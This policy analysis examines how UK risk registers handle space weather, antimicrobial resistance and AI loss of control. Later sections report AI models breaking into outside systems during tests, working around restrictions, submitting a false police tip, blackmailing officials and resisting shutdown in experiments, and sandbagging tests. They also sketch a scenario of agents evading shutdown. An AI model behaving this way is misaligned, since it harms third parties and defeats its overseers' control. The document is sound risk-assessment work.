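Incidents have influenced other governments too. The OECD adopted its recommendation on critical risks in 2014, after a series of crises that included the ash cloud and the 2011 earthquake in Japan. In its later report on emerging risks, the OECD notes that South Korea reformed its system in response to incidents. Germany's pandemic scenario and the American Act show that an incident at home is not always necessary, although the German scenario still relied on SARS abroad.

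These comparisons are limited because they mostly cover wealthy countries and because the OECD relies partly on governments' own answers to a questionnaire. Official documents also seldom record the proposed hazards that officials rejected. In 2020, for example, the German government explained how its agencies had come to suggest a coronavirus, but did not list the other suggestions. Researchers can therefore study how some unusual hazards got onto a list, but cannot calculate how often proposals to add such hazards succeed.

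### Which differences matter for a speculative hazard

A legal mandate makes the most difference when it covers the hazard itself. German law required a risk analysis but left the choice of hazards to officials, who could have picked something other than a pandemic in 2012. Congress gave American officials much less freedom. They could have chosen a technology other than AI for detailed study, but would have had to justify leaving AI off a list of all potential catastrophes. In the UK, whoever wants to add a hazard has to justify it.

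A longer time horizon matters mainly for risks that are growing. For any rare hazard with the same chance every year, the chance over 30 years is about six times the chance over five, so the ranking of such hazards hardly changes. But if a risk is about to rise sharply, an assessor with a five-year horizon could put it in the lowest band just before it became serious, while a 30-year estimate would include the dangerous years.

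Secrecy limits who can notice an omission. British earth scientists could not see that officials had dropped the aviation risk in 2009. In Germany, anyone could read the Modi-SARS scenario, and MPs quoted it by page number when they questioned the government in 2020. Publication made it easier to hold ministers to account afterwards, but it did not get them to prepare in time. According to the OECD, publishing a register is now common but was an exception in 2016. It also found that governments still often fail to use their risk assessments when deciding what to invest in.

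The right to propose a hazard is most useful to people who have an agency's support. German agencies could suggest a pandemic and give the work to the Robert Koch Institute, which had the experts to model one. The OECD also found that dedicated institutional roles help governments identify emerging risks methodically. A hazard that falls between agencies has no such advocate, and officials may not want to take it on. The American official told the OECD that leaders hesitate to accept a new risk without extra money because they could be blamed if something goes wrong. Congress addressed part of this problem in the Act of 2022 by making one department responsible for the whole list, including hazards that no agency had asked to take on.

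## After listing: what changed and what did not

A UK department that takes responsibility for a listed risk gets no extra money automatically. It must fund preparations from its existing budget or bid for more, so a hazard can stay in the register for years while little happens. The fullest evidence on what follows a listing comes from the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament. It examined preparations for severe space weather and published its findings in March 2026, about 15 years after officials added the hazard to the classified assessment.

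### Better forecasts of solar storms

The Met Office opened its Space Weather Operations Centre in 2014. It is one of only a few centres in the world that forecast space weather around the clock. The Dutch weather service uses its forecasts, and South Africa's space agency uses the centre to train forecasters. The centre's budget rose from £3.7 million in 2024-25 to about £6.7 million in 2025-26, and should average £11.2 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30.

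The UK has committed far more, around £300 million, to Vigil, a European Space Agency satellite that should improve predictions of when a coronal mass ejection, an eruption from the Sun, will reach the Earth. That is just over half of the mission's funding so far. The satellite should launch in 2031 and operate for five years. Forecasters can now estimate an ejection's arrival 18 to 96 hours ahead, but they can reliably estimate its intensity only about half an hour ahead. They depend mainly on nine satellites, nearly all American, and five of these are past their design life. Such satellites often last much longer than planned, but the UK has little control over whether anyone replaces them.

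The government also paid for a £20 million research programme on instruments and models. Forecasters already use some of its results in live systems, according to WebWire's *UK strengthens defenses against severe solar storms*.

### Slower progress on response plans

The UK government published its first space weather strategy in 2015 and its second, the *UK Severe Space Weather Preparedness Strategy*, in 2021. The second contains 12 broad commitments for the next five years, but officials stopped formally tracking them in August 2023. The National Audit Office found that the government had not decided how resilient it wanted the country to be, how much disruption it would accept, or what the work would cost. Without a target, nobody can tell whether £6.7 million a year for forecasting is too little or too much.

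One aim was for departments, industry and local resilience forums to have response plans clearly linked to space weather by 2026. In 2023 the energy department, which coordinated the work, asked other departments to summarise the plans for 14 sectors. It received six replies. Only the aviation reply described any planning specific to space weather, although the energy department separately found some in the electricity sector. In 2024 it asked departments for their own plans, and again few replied. Departments said they had other priorities, too few staff or no way to engage with the sector concerned.

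General emergency plans would cover some of the effects, such as power cuts. But forecasters can predict an ordinary storm earlier and say which regions it will hit, so a plan that relies on such forecasts may fail in a solar storm. The auditors found no evidence that departments relying on general plans had checked whether those plans were suitable.

The energy department held three discussion exercises in 2024. The one in July showed that nobody had arranged to notify local resilience forums of a severe event. Officials had planned to follow the discussions with industry simulations, but in December they postponed the simulations because the response plans were not ready. This was reasonable, but it delayed the best test of the plans. The UK has still not held a full simulation with local responders, although Australia and the United States have. The Cabinet Office runs one large national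 exercise a year, and none of those planned covers severe space weather.

Solar storms in May 2024 and November 2025 tested forecasting and coordination, which worked fairly well. Neither storm did enough damage to test the rest of the response.

### Who was in charge

The government's 2021 strategy named the business department as the lead for severe space weather. The government broke up that department in 2023, and the energy department took over coordination without being formally appointed overall lead. It had the equivalent of half a full-time employee for the job and struggled to get senior officials to attend the steering group.

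The science department, the Met Office's parent department, took over the role in April 2025, but the government did not formalise the transfer until December. The steering group should have met every quarter, but the auditors found no evidence of a meeting between December 2024 and November 2025. The science department then hired two specialists. The role may since have moved again, because the Ministry of Defence and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the UK government's *UK Space Strategy* (2026) in September of that year.

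In March 2026 the auditors found that four public bodies shared responsibility for space weather and that there was some confusion among officials about who did what. Three months later, a minister told MPs that each risk "is owned by a single Department" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

One part of the risk is that particles from the Sun can damage microelectronics or cause computer errors. Officials had been looking since August 2023 for a policy team to assess this danger and plan for it, but no team had agreed by March 2026. Yet in November 2025 airlines had grounded about 6,000 aircraft for repairs after a computer malfunction, which the manufacturer blamed on solar radiation, caused one to lose altitude.

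Forecasting probably progressed further than response planning because it required fewer organisations to act. The Met Office could build a forecasting centre with its own specialists and a fairly small budget. Preparing the railways, hospitals and telephone networks required several departments to give time to a hazard that was nobody's main concern, and the coordinating department had no power to make them do so.

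### Missed targets on antimicrobial resistance

Unlike space weather, antimicrobial resistance had measurable targets and a much larger budget. The government spent about £567 million directly on it in the four years to March 2024. But the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government is addressing antimicrobial resistance* (2025) found that the government had met only one of the five targets in its plan for 2019 to 2024, and had met it late.

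| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Halve certain bloodstream infections linked to healthcare by 2023-24 | Down 1.5% from 2016-17 |
| Cut specified drug-resistant infections by 10% between 2018 and 2025 | Up 13% by 2023 |
| Cut antimicrobial use in people by 15% by 2024 | Down 6% by 2023 |
| Cut antibiotic use in food-producing animals by 25% between 2016 and 2020 | Down 22.6% by 2020; target met in 2021 |
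| Report the share of prescriptions supported by a diagnostic test or similar tool by 2024 | Not achieved, because the NHS lacked the data |

The plan also contained 128 other commitments for the health and environment departments. By January 2024 the departments had completed seven and thought another 46 were highly likely to succeed. None of the commitments had a deadline.

The government met its target for farm animals even though the environment department, which is responsible for them, received only 3% of the funding. The department relied on persuading vets and farmers to cut antibiotic use voluntarily, and had their support from an early stage. The health department had to change the habits of millions of patients and prescribers during a pandemic. Officials also admitted that they had set the infection targets too high because they had expected to repeat the NHS's success against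 MRSA.

The government set easier targets for 2024 to 2029. It now aims to prevent any increase in the two kinds of infection and to cut antibiotic use in people by 5%. Officials say that holding the bloodstream infections steady would leave them 17% below the level forecast for 2029, which implies a rise of about a fifth without further action. The auditors accepted that the new targets were more achievable but questioned whether meeting them would bring the country closer to its 20-year goal of containing resistance.

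The new plan is easier to monitor. Officials have divided its 30 commitments into 503 tasks with named owners, according to the UK government's report on the plan's first year, *UK 2024 to 2029 antimicrobial resistance national action plan* (2025). The government also reports that general practices in England issued 1.1 million fewer antibiotic prescriptions in 2023-24 than in the year before, a fall of 3.2%. The new plan cannot have caused this fall, because the government published it in May 2024, after that year had ended.

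### How much of this was due to listing

The dates suggest that listing had little influence on the government's work on antimicrobial resistance. The government published its first strategy in 2000, 15 years before the hazard appeared in the public register, and its latest plan nine months after removing the hazard from the register. The health and environment departments worried that labelling resistance "chronic" would make it less visible and lower its priority for funding, but they later told the auditors that they thought this unlikely.

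For space weather, the order of events more strongly suggests that listing led to action. The forecasting centre, both strategies and the steering group all came after the listing. But the steering group followed a recommendation from the Royal Academy of Engineering, whose study might have had some influence even if space weather had not been listed. The electricity industry also began preparing before the listing. Since 2003, National Grid has required new transformers to withstand the currents that solar storms cause.

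Vigil is harder to attribute to the UK's register. Sixteen other countries are helping to pay for it, so its appeal does not depend on the register. Britain also invests in the European Space Agency to develop its own space industry. In 2025 the science department justified Vigil partly on grounds of national resilience, but the UK had already been funding it for six years.

The most direct evidence comes from the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets. For the first time, the Cabinet Office asked departments which of their bids would reduce risks in the classified assessment, and used the answers to advise the Treasury. Space weather was a large part of the case for five packages of bids, all from the science department, which says they have since received funding. An unlisted hazard could not have helped a bid in this way. However, four of the five packages continued or extended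 existing work. The fifth was for alternatives to satellite navigation, which the department invests in mainly because of other risks. Listing may therefore have protected existing programmes more than it created new ones.

Outside defence, which the auditors did not examine, the government knew of specific procedures for reducing the damage only in electricity and aviation. The same entry applied to every sector, so it cannot explain this difference. Electricity companies had seen a solar storm damage their equipment in 1989, and they receive forecasts made specially for them.

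Roger Hargreaves, who still runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, described a similar effect of experience to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026 (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He said that businesses became much more interested in resilience after cyber attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer, and that advice given in advance sometimes has little effect until people see an emergency for themselves.

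Better evidence would compare what happened after listing with what would have happened without it. An auditor with access to classified papers could compare hazards that only just qualified for the assessment with those that officials left on the list of "risks under review". If the listed hazards later received more staff, money and exercises, listing probably made a difference. The auditor could also check internal papers for whether officials proposed a project before or after the listing, and whether they cited the listing when they asked for money. A comparison with similar countries that did not list the hazard would be weaker evidence, because those countries differ in other ways too.

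Official estimates of a plan's success do not always separate its effect from other causes. The health department believes that the bloodstream infections were about 20% lower in 2023-24 than they would have been with neither its plan nor the pandemic. But people mixed less and washed their hands more during the pandemic, so the figure does not show how much of the reduction came from the plan.

### Signs of an entry that exists only on paper

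A listed hazard may be getting little attention if it has no owner, budget line or exercises, and nobody has ever revised its scenario. Neither space weather nor antimicrobial resistance meets all four conditions, but both have gaps.

| Test | Severe space weather | Antimicrobial resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Shared by four bodies; none for microelectronics | Two main departments; named owners for 503 tasks |
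| Budget | A budget for forecasting, but total spending unknown | About £567 million over four years |
| Exercises | Three discussions in 2024, no full simulation | Some local workshops in 2024, no national exercise |
| Scenario | Revised four times since 2012 | No scored scenario on the chronic list |

An exercise is the most revealing of the four because people from several organisations have to explain what they would do, which makes missing plans hard to hide. Experts can revise a scenario without any department changing its plans, and a department can accept ownership of a risk without assigning anyone to work on it. But an exercise achieves little if nobody acts on the results, and the government had not carried out all the recommendations from the 2024 exercises when the auditors reported.

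### Whether an entry is worth having

The best argument for listing a hazard is that it gives outsiders a department to hold responsible. Because one department had the job of collecting the plans, the auditors could ask why 14 requests had produced six replies. They chose space weather for a series of reviews of risks in the classified assessment. Their report on antimicrobial resistance led to a March 2025 hearing of the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending. The committee reported in June, and the government had to reply in August. Parliament can also investigate an unlisted hazard, but it is less likely to find a department that has already accepted responsibility for it.

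Government departments also have statutory powers that an expert group or a coordinating unit lacks, and they oversee the public bodies that would have to act. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, made this point in evidence published by UK Parliament. Dame Angela Eagle, the security minister, defended the system for a different reason, telling the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that the people who know a sector best should plan for its emergencies. That works well for electricity, but less well for microelectronics, which are in every sector.

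The argument against listing is that it can make a hazard look under control when it is not. The UK government says its lead departments plan for every risk in the classified assessment. A minister who read this would be surprised to learn that most sectors have no specific plan for a solar storm. The Cabinet Office told the auditors that it was sufficiently reassured about the government's focus on antimicrobial resistance, although no national exercise had ever included it. Praise from abroad can add to this confidence. A peer who opened a Lords debate in January 2023 recalled hearing that other governments considered the UK's assessment a "gold standard", even though it had badly underestimated a coronavirus (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

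This is a good reason to check what happens after listing, but a weak reason to leave a hazard off the register. Without an entry, severe space weather would probably have had even fewer response plans, and officials would have had less reason to ask for them. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) calls for a national strategy with measurable objectives and regular tests of the plans. If the government had set such objectives for space weather in 2021, the auditors could have measured its progress against them five years later.

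## Where AI loss of control stands in official risk assessments

A hazard can get government attention without an entry in the national risk register, as antimicrobial resistance did for years. AI loss of control is in a similar position in the UK. A government institute studies it, and the science department includes it in its own risk register. But as of July 2026, the national register gave emergency planners no scenario for it.

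### AI on the chronic list

The UK government listed AI as a chronic risk in its 2023 national risk register and again in the January 2025 edition. It published its analysis of the chronic risks that July in *Chronic risks analysis*.

The AI chapter of that document is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government discusses biased decisions, privacy, fraud, disinformation, lost jobs and the lower tax income that could follow. The longer-term uncertainties include an AI arms race between countries. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear, and the nearest passage is a remark in the definition that rapid advances could outpace safety measures.

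The chapter also links AI to the acute risks of cyber attacks and of attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In both, a person uses AI to do harm. A loss-of-control emergency might have no attacker, so adding AI to official assessments of attacks would not cover it.

The timetable for updating the analysis is another problem. According to the chapter, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, or grows eight- to sixteenfold a year. Yet the government called the analysis a snapshot and promised only to publish a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

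The treatment of AI changed little in July 2026. The UK government's guide to the new register listed AI as a chronic risk alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It also explained that automating cyber attacks with AI makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. Defence Online (2026) reported that the new entries include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. On the same day, the Cabinet Office described AI as a risk to the economy, jobs and social trust, with deepfakes as its main example. The government says it continues to monitor how AI affects the risks in the register, but this only helps with hazards the register already includes.

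### The science department's register

In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked the Cabinet Office whether the next national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February without making a commitment. He said that officials keep all the risks in the register under review and that the list of chronic risks already covers the challenges of AI. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has an AI risk register covering the full range of AI risks to the UK, including loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

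So officials have already done some of the work. Jarvis did not say how severe these scenarios are, whether anyone has estimated their likelihood, or who would respond if one happened. The health department had put antimicrobial resistance on its own register by March 2014, a year before it appeared in the national one, so a departmental listing can be a step towards a national entry. But until AI loss of control has a national entry, hospitals, power companies and local forums have no scenario to plan from.

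Finding an owner for the risk of AI loss of control should be easier than it was for solar storms. The science department set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. It works with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. One team at the institute designs ways to stop AI systems undermining human control, for example by having people check behaviour that an AI monitor has flagged. Another funds research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Most of this work aims at prevention, but an entry in the national register would also require plans for when prevention fails.

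Officials and ministers have also acknowledged the risk publicly. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, included AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" in his annual threat update. He said he was not predicting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. Later that month Baroness Eaton asked whether the government had assessed what superintelligent AI could mean for national security (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd answered for the government in November that the possibility of such systems "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament). In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Warnings about AI loss of control have thus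 reached government, which Earth scientists struggled to achieve with Icelandic ash, but they have not yet led to a risk register entry.

### What expert reviews can establish

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, is the broadest review of the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the UK's science department hosts its secretariat. More than 100 independent experts wrote the second edition, published on 3 February 2026, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts 1,451 references in that edition.

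In the first edition, from January 2025, the experts described two ways of losing control, which the House of Lords Library summarises. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising AI systems properly. The systems' decisions may be too fast or complex to follow, people may trust them too much, or companies may automate more than is safe to keep up with competitors. In active loss of control, the systems themselves undermine human control. Somebody might have designed them to, or they might be misaligned, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. A misaligned system might, for example, deceive its overseers to achieve a goal.

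A review like this gives an assessor a good basis for describing how loss of control could happen. It also shows where specialists disagree, which individual experts may not make clear. The space weather group similarly reviewed the published research on solar storms. But that group could give a value for a once-in-a-century storm, whereas AI researchers have no equivalent measurements. They disagree about when active loss of control will become a significant risk, and some doubt that it ever will.

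Reviews also go out of date quickly. The House of Lords Library wrote in its briefing for a debate in January 2026 that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, citing sources from January and October 2025. Since then, models have broken into real companies' systems during tests, so an assessor would need to check whether experts still agree.

Some experts give probabilities, but these are hard to use. Lord Fairfax of Cameron told peers that the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25% (Parallel Parliament (2026)). As he quoted it, the estimate has no time limit. Spread evenly over a century, it comes to about 0.5–1.4% in any five-year period, which falls in the register's second or third likelihood band. Spread over ten years, it would be 5–13% per five-year period, in the fourth band. The figure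 may also include people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe. It covers only the destruction of humanity, but a much less severe loss of control could still be a national emergency.

### What laboratory tests can establish

Researchers can test directly whether a model has the abilities it would need to escape control. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that some of these abilities were improving. Researchers can repeat these tests on each new model, so an assessor can follow the trend even without knowing the overall risk.

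Other tests examine how models behave under pressure. In work cited by the House of Lords Library, Lynch and colleagues gave autonomous models harmless business goals in a fictional company. Some models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information or disobeyed commands. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park told peers about a similar experiment, in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it down. He called it a glimpse of what losing control looks like.

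These experiments show that a model can behave this way without anyone asking it to, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to stress-test the models. Estimating that likelihood would also require data on how often similar situations arise in practice.

A reassuring test result is harder to interpret than a worrying one. Researchers are concerned about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. A model that fails to escape in a test may be unable to escape, or it may have recognised the test and failed deliberately, a possibility that assessors of floods and solar storms do not have to consider.

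### Models that broke into real systems in 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

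Anthropic blamed the configuration error only in part. It judged that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it called this behaviour misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which do not include a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). Google confirmed that its models had done the same, and The Indian Express reported that three companies were hacked (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model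 gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

In October, Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

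One of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

These incidents are best described as near misses, like the British Airways flight that survived volcanic ash in 1982. They were not loss-of-control emergencies, because regaining control was neither very costly nor impossible. Anthropic, for example, could still cut its models off from the internet. The incidents show that a model can break into a real organisation that nobody meant it to attack, and that its developer may not notice for weeks.

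One objection is that several of these models were taking part in hacking tests, so their developers had asked them to break into systems, though not the ones they attacked. This makes the break-ins weaker evidence about how AI systems behave in ordinary work, such as booking travel or writing software. The cases Anthropic disclosed in October partly answer the objection, because some happened during internal use and most involved a model getting around a restriction.

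In the four incidents it examined, Anthropic found recklessness combined with human error, and no deception. An official who wanted to stay close to observed events would therefore start with a scenario in which a capable model misjudges its situation and causes damage before anyone notices. This requires fewer assumptions than the scenario at the center of much public discussion, in which AI systems deceive people in order to escape.

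The incidents do not establish a likelihood. The companies' accounts omit how many tests ended without a break-in, so no one can calculate a rate from them, and a rate for tests would not apply to everyday use. As with other near misses, the number of known incidents also depends on how willing companies are to disclose them.

Counting incidents doesn't put a useful limit on the danger either. If we treat Anthropic's four incidents, Google's three companies and Meta's one as eight separate break-ins, none of which ended in disaster, then by the formula for clean records up to 31% of such break-ins could still end in one. The true share is presumably far lower, but the evidence for that is what the models did rather than the number of cases.

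The impact of a national emergency is just as hard to estimate from these events. The ash cloud gave assessors a real emergency to scale up, but the break-ins caused no comparable disruption. Assessors could use the damage estimates from the register's cyber attack scenarios, but those are based on attackers who stop once they get what they want or get caught.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the developers, who decide what to investigate and how to describe it. Anthropic called its own models' behaviour misaligned, which makes its account more credible because a milder description would have suited it better. But the police in Philadelphia judged the seriousness of the false tip differently from Anthropic, and other affected organisations might too. A government assessor should therefore ask for the records of what each model did as well as the company's conclusions.

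### Who is asking for an entry

Many people want the government to do more about AI loss of control, but few ask for an entry in the national risk register. The table lists requests made in Parliament up to February 2026 and those made by research and campaign organisations covered in the House of Lords Library's briefing.

| Who | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Iqbal Mohamed MP | Loss-of-control scenarios in the next National Risk Register |
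| Lord Fairfax | Public recognition that superintelligence threatens extinction, a ban on developing it in the UK, and an international agreement to prohibit it |
| Lord Goldsmith | Acknowledgement of the existential risk, and a ban on superintelligence until people know how to control it |
| Baroness Foster | An account of the government's risk analysis and action plan |
| Baroness Kidron | More autonomy and power for the AI Security Institute |
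| ControlAI, a campaign group | Regulation of the most powerful AI systems and a ban on superintelligence |
| RAND Europe | A shared definition of loss of control, criteria for detecting it, and plans for escalation and containment |
| Centre for AI Safety | No autonomous AI in critical infrastructure, international off switches, and liability for cloud companies |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Mandatory testing before release, reporting duties, and powers for regulators to intervene |

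Lord Fairfax, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and Baroness Kidron made their requests in a Lords debate on 8 January 2026. Lord Fairfax prepared his speech with help from ControlAI, a group that more than 100 parliamentarians support, so his requests are not fully independent of the group's.

People who fear superintelligence have a good reason to focus on preventing it. Lord Fairfax argued that such a system would stop anyone from switching it off (Parallel Parliament). If so, an emergency plan would help little, and only a ban would offer real protection. He also said companies might develop superintelligence as early as 2030. That is within the five-year period the register uses for accidents, so on his view the short horizon is no reason to leave the hazard out.

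RAND Europe instead assumed that people could detect and contain at least some incidents. The government had commissioned RAND Europe's report, published in July 2025, to improve preparedness for loss of control. The report's recommendations are close to what a risk register entry would require, since a department cannot score a hazard or run exercises for it without an agreed definition. RAND Europe also suggested that governments consider mandatory incident reporting. The two-month delay over the false tip in Philadelphia is an argument for it.

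Not everyone in the Lords debate shared the fear of superintelligence. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle doubted that current kinds of language model would ever reach human-level intelligence, and worried more about public services depending on AI that could fail in a power cut. Baroness Kidron expected people to lose control because they had designed systems in which nobody was responsible or able to intervene in time. That is close to passive loss of control and, like the break-ins later in the year, does not depend on superintelligence.

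At a House of Lords National Resilience Committee hearing on 9 July 2026, Paddy McGuinness mentioned businesses' concern about AI tools that find weaknesses in computer networks, including Anthropic's Mythos (House of Lords National Resilience Committee). He was discussing what such tools would reveal about companies' defences. Three weeks later Anthropic began disclosing that its models had broken into outside systems without anyone intending it.

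In the summary of its November report, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee quotes the head of MI5 as saying that AI is "supercharging" risks ranging from cyber attacks to biological weapons. This again presents AI as making other hazards worse. The committee's list of key recommendations covers cyber regulation and expertise in emerging technologies, but has nothing specific on loss of control (House of Lords National Resilience Committee).

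The House of Lords National Resilience Committee also makes a more general recommendation, which may matter more. It wants the government to stop treating emerging threats as distant or hypothetical, and to include them in national risk assessments, plans and exercises once they are identified. The science department has already identified AI loss of control and included it in its own register. The government normally replies to Lords committees within two months, so it should respond in January 2027.

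## Drafting, placing and timing an entry for AI loss of control

Like any other acute risk, AI loss of control would need a scenario, an impact score, a likelihood band and an owner before it could enter the register. The science department is the obvious owner, but the UK government has not published a scenario, impact score or likelihood band. An invented example helps show which of these three officials could produce now and which they would have to guess.

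### Choosing the size of the event

Experts define loss of control in different ways, which affects what a scenario can include. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compare two definitions negotiated by large groups of specialists. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The International AI Safety Report adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". In 2025 a coding agent wiped a company's database even though its users had told it to change nothing, which arguably met the first definition but not the second.

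Stix and colleagues therefore grade loss of control by its severity (how many people it harms and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain, costing less than about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | As severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction |

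The $1.4 billion line is the threshold that American officials set in 2011 for cyber attacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. It is too high for the UK register, which has an entry for volcanic ash although the 2010 closure cost the UK only hundreds of millions of pounds. The grading also has a technical weakness, because Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot separate a brief disaster from a mild problem that nobody can stop.

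Still, the middle grade suits a register, because it describes an emergency that responders can eventually end. The published literature offers little help in writing such a scenario. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and even the lowest estimate, about $30 billion, falls in the register's top band for economic harm.

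A smaller scenario could look like this.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Start | AI agents maintain computer systems for several hundred UK organisations. After an update, they begin to treat security restrictions as faults and work around them. Nobody intends this. |
| Spread | The agents create new accounts and restart one another. Their supplier notices after a week. |
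| Loss of control | For ten days, shutdown commands do not work reliably, and engineers cannot tell which systems the agents can still reach. |
| Consequences | Hospitals cancel operations, and payments and deliveries are late. Sixty people die because of delayed care. The economy loses £4 billion. |
| End | Engineers disconnect and rebuild the affected systems. Most services return within a month. |
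| Capabilities needed | Manual procedures in hospitals, clean backups, a contact at the supplier, and the authority to disconnect many organisations at once. |

The numbers are invented, but some details have precedents. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent was outside its test area for a week before the company realised, and that by then someone had already told the FBI. The spread across organisations resembles that of the July 2024 IT outage.

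The example doesn't specify why the agents misbehave. Stix and colleagues argue that either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control, and that malfunctions would still happen even if researchers solved alignment. Emergency planners therefore don't have to decide whether AI systems have goals of their own. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* supports this approach, because it describes the assessed risks as a "cause-agnostic basis" for planning.

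As with pandemics, the entry would be more useful with a few variations, each testing a different part of the response. For example, the agents might hide what they are doing or copy themselves to servers abroad.

### Why a takeover scenario would probably not qualify

In a takeover scenario, AI systems permanently remove people's power over their own future, or kill everyone. Severity alone would not keep this scenario off the register, since the top impact band has no upper limit. The old likelihood threshold might not exclude it either, because Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, around 100 times the minimum.

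The requirement for evidence is a bigger obstacle. The older method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released requires a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on material such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Nobody has comparable material on an AI takeover. Officials also use scenarios to decide what responders need, but they cannot plan hospital beds or engineers for an event that leaves nobody able to respond.

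Leaving out the takeover scenario, like leaving out the deadliest forms of bird flu, takes away a reason for ministers to spend more on prevention. If the only scenario in the register ends with engineers regaining control, planners may also assume that engineers always will. The entry could reduce this danger by describing what would make the event harder to stop and how early someone would have to act.

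The smaller scenario has a different problem because it overlaps with existing entries. Under the older method, a cross-government steering group asked whether a proposed risk had consequences that no other risk captured, or was much more likely than others with similar consequences. Cancelled operations and late payments could also follow a cyber attack or a "digital resilience failure", so officials could reasonably reject the proposal or add it to the digital entry as a variation.

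The best case for a separate entry is that AI loss of control would need a different response from an ordinary outage. After a faulty update, engineers can install a corrected one, and the repaired computers stay repaired. AI agents that keep restoring their own access might return unless many organisations disconnect at the same time, and somebody would need the power to order that. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says the government lacks the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Planners preparing for an ordinary outage might never notice this gap.

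### Scoring the example

The impact score is easier to set than the likelihood, because the scenario specifies the harm. Sixty deaths score 3 on the UK scale and a £4 billion loss scores 4. The overall score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so a 4 ("significant") is reasonable. But a closer look at essential services could raise it, as happened with drinking water.

To estimate the likelihood, officials could break the scenario into steps, as the Blackett review suggests for disasters that have never happened. Suppose that AI agents escape their limits five times a year worldwide, and that one escape in 20 involves a product that many organisations use. Suppose also that one in ten of those escapes spreads between organisations, and that one in ten of those that spread resists shutdown and seriously affects the UK. Such an event would then happen once in 400 years on average.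 Its chance of happening within five years would be 1.2%, which is in the third band.

All of these inputs are guesses. Doubling each of the three fractions would raise the five-year chance to 9.5%, in the fourth band, and halving each would lower it to 0.16%, in the first. An assessor could therefore put the example in the third band, but only with a very low confidence rating. The entry on digital resilience failure is similarly uncertain.

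The next table shows the band for each of three possible likelihoods, and how the band changes if officials class the event as malicious and score it over two years. The table assumes a constant yearly chance.

| Chance in five years | Band if non-malicious | Chance in two years | Band if malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.04% | 1 |
| 1% | On the line between 2 and 3 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4.1% | 3 |

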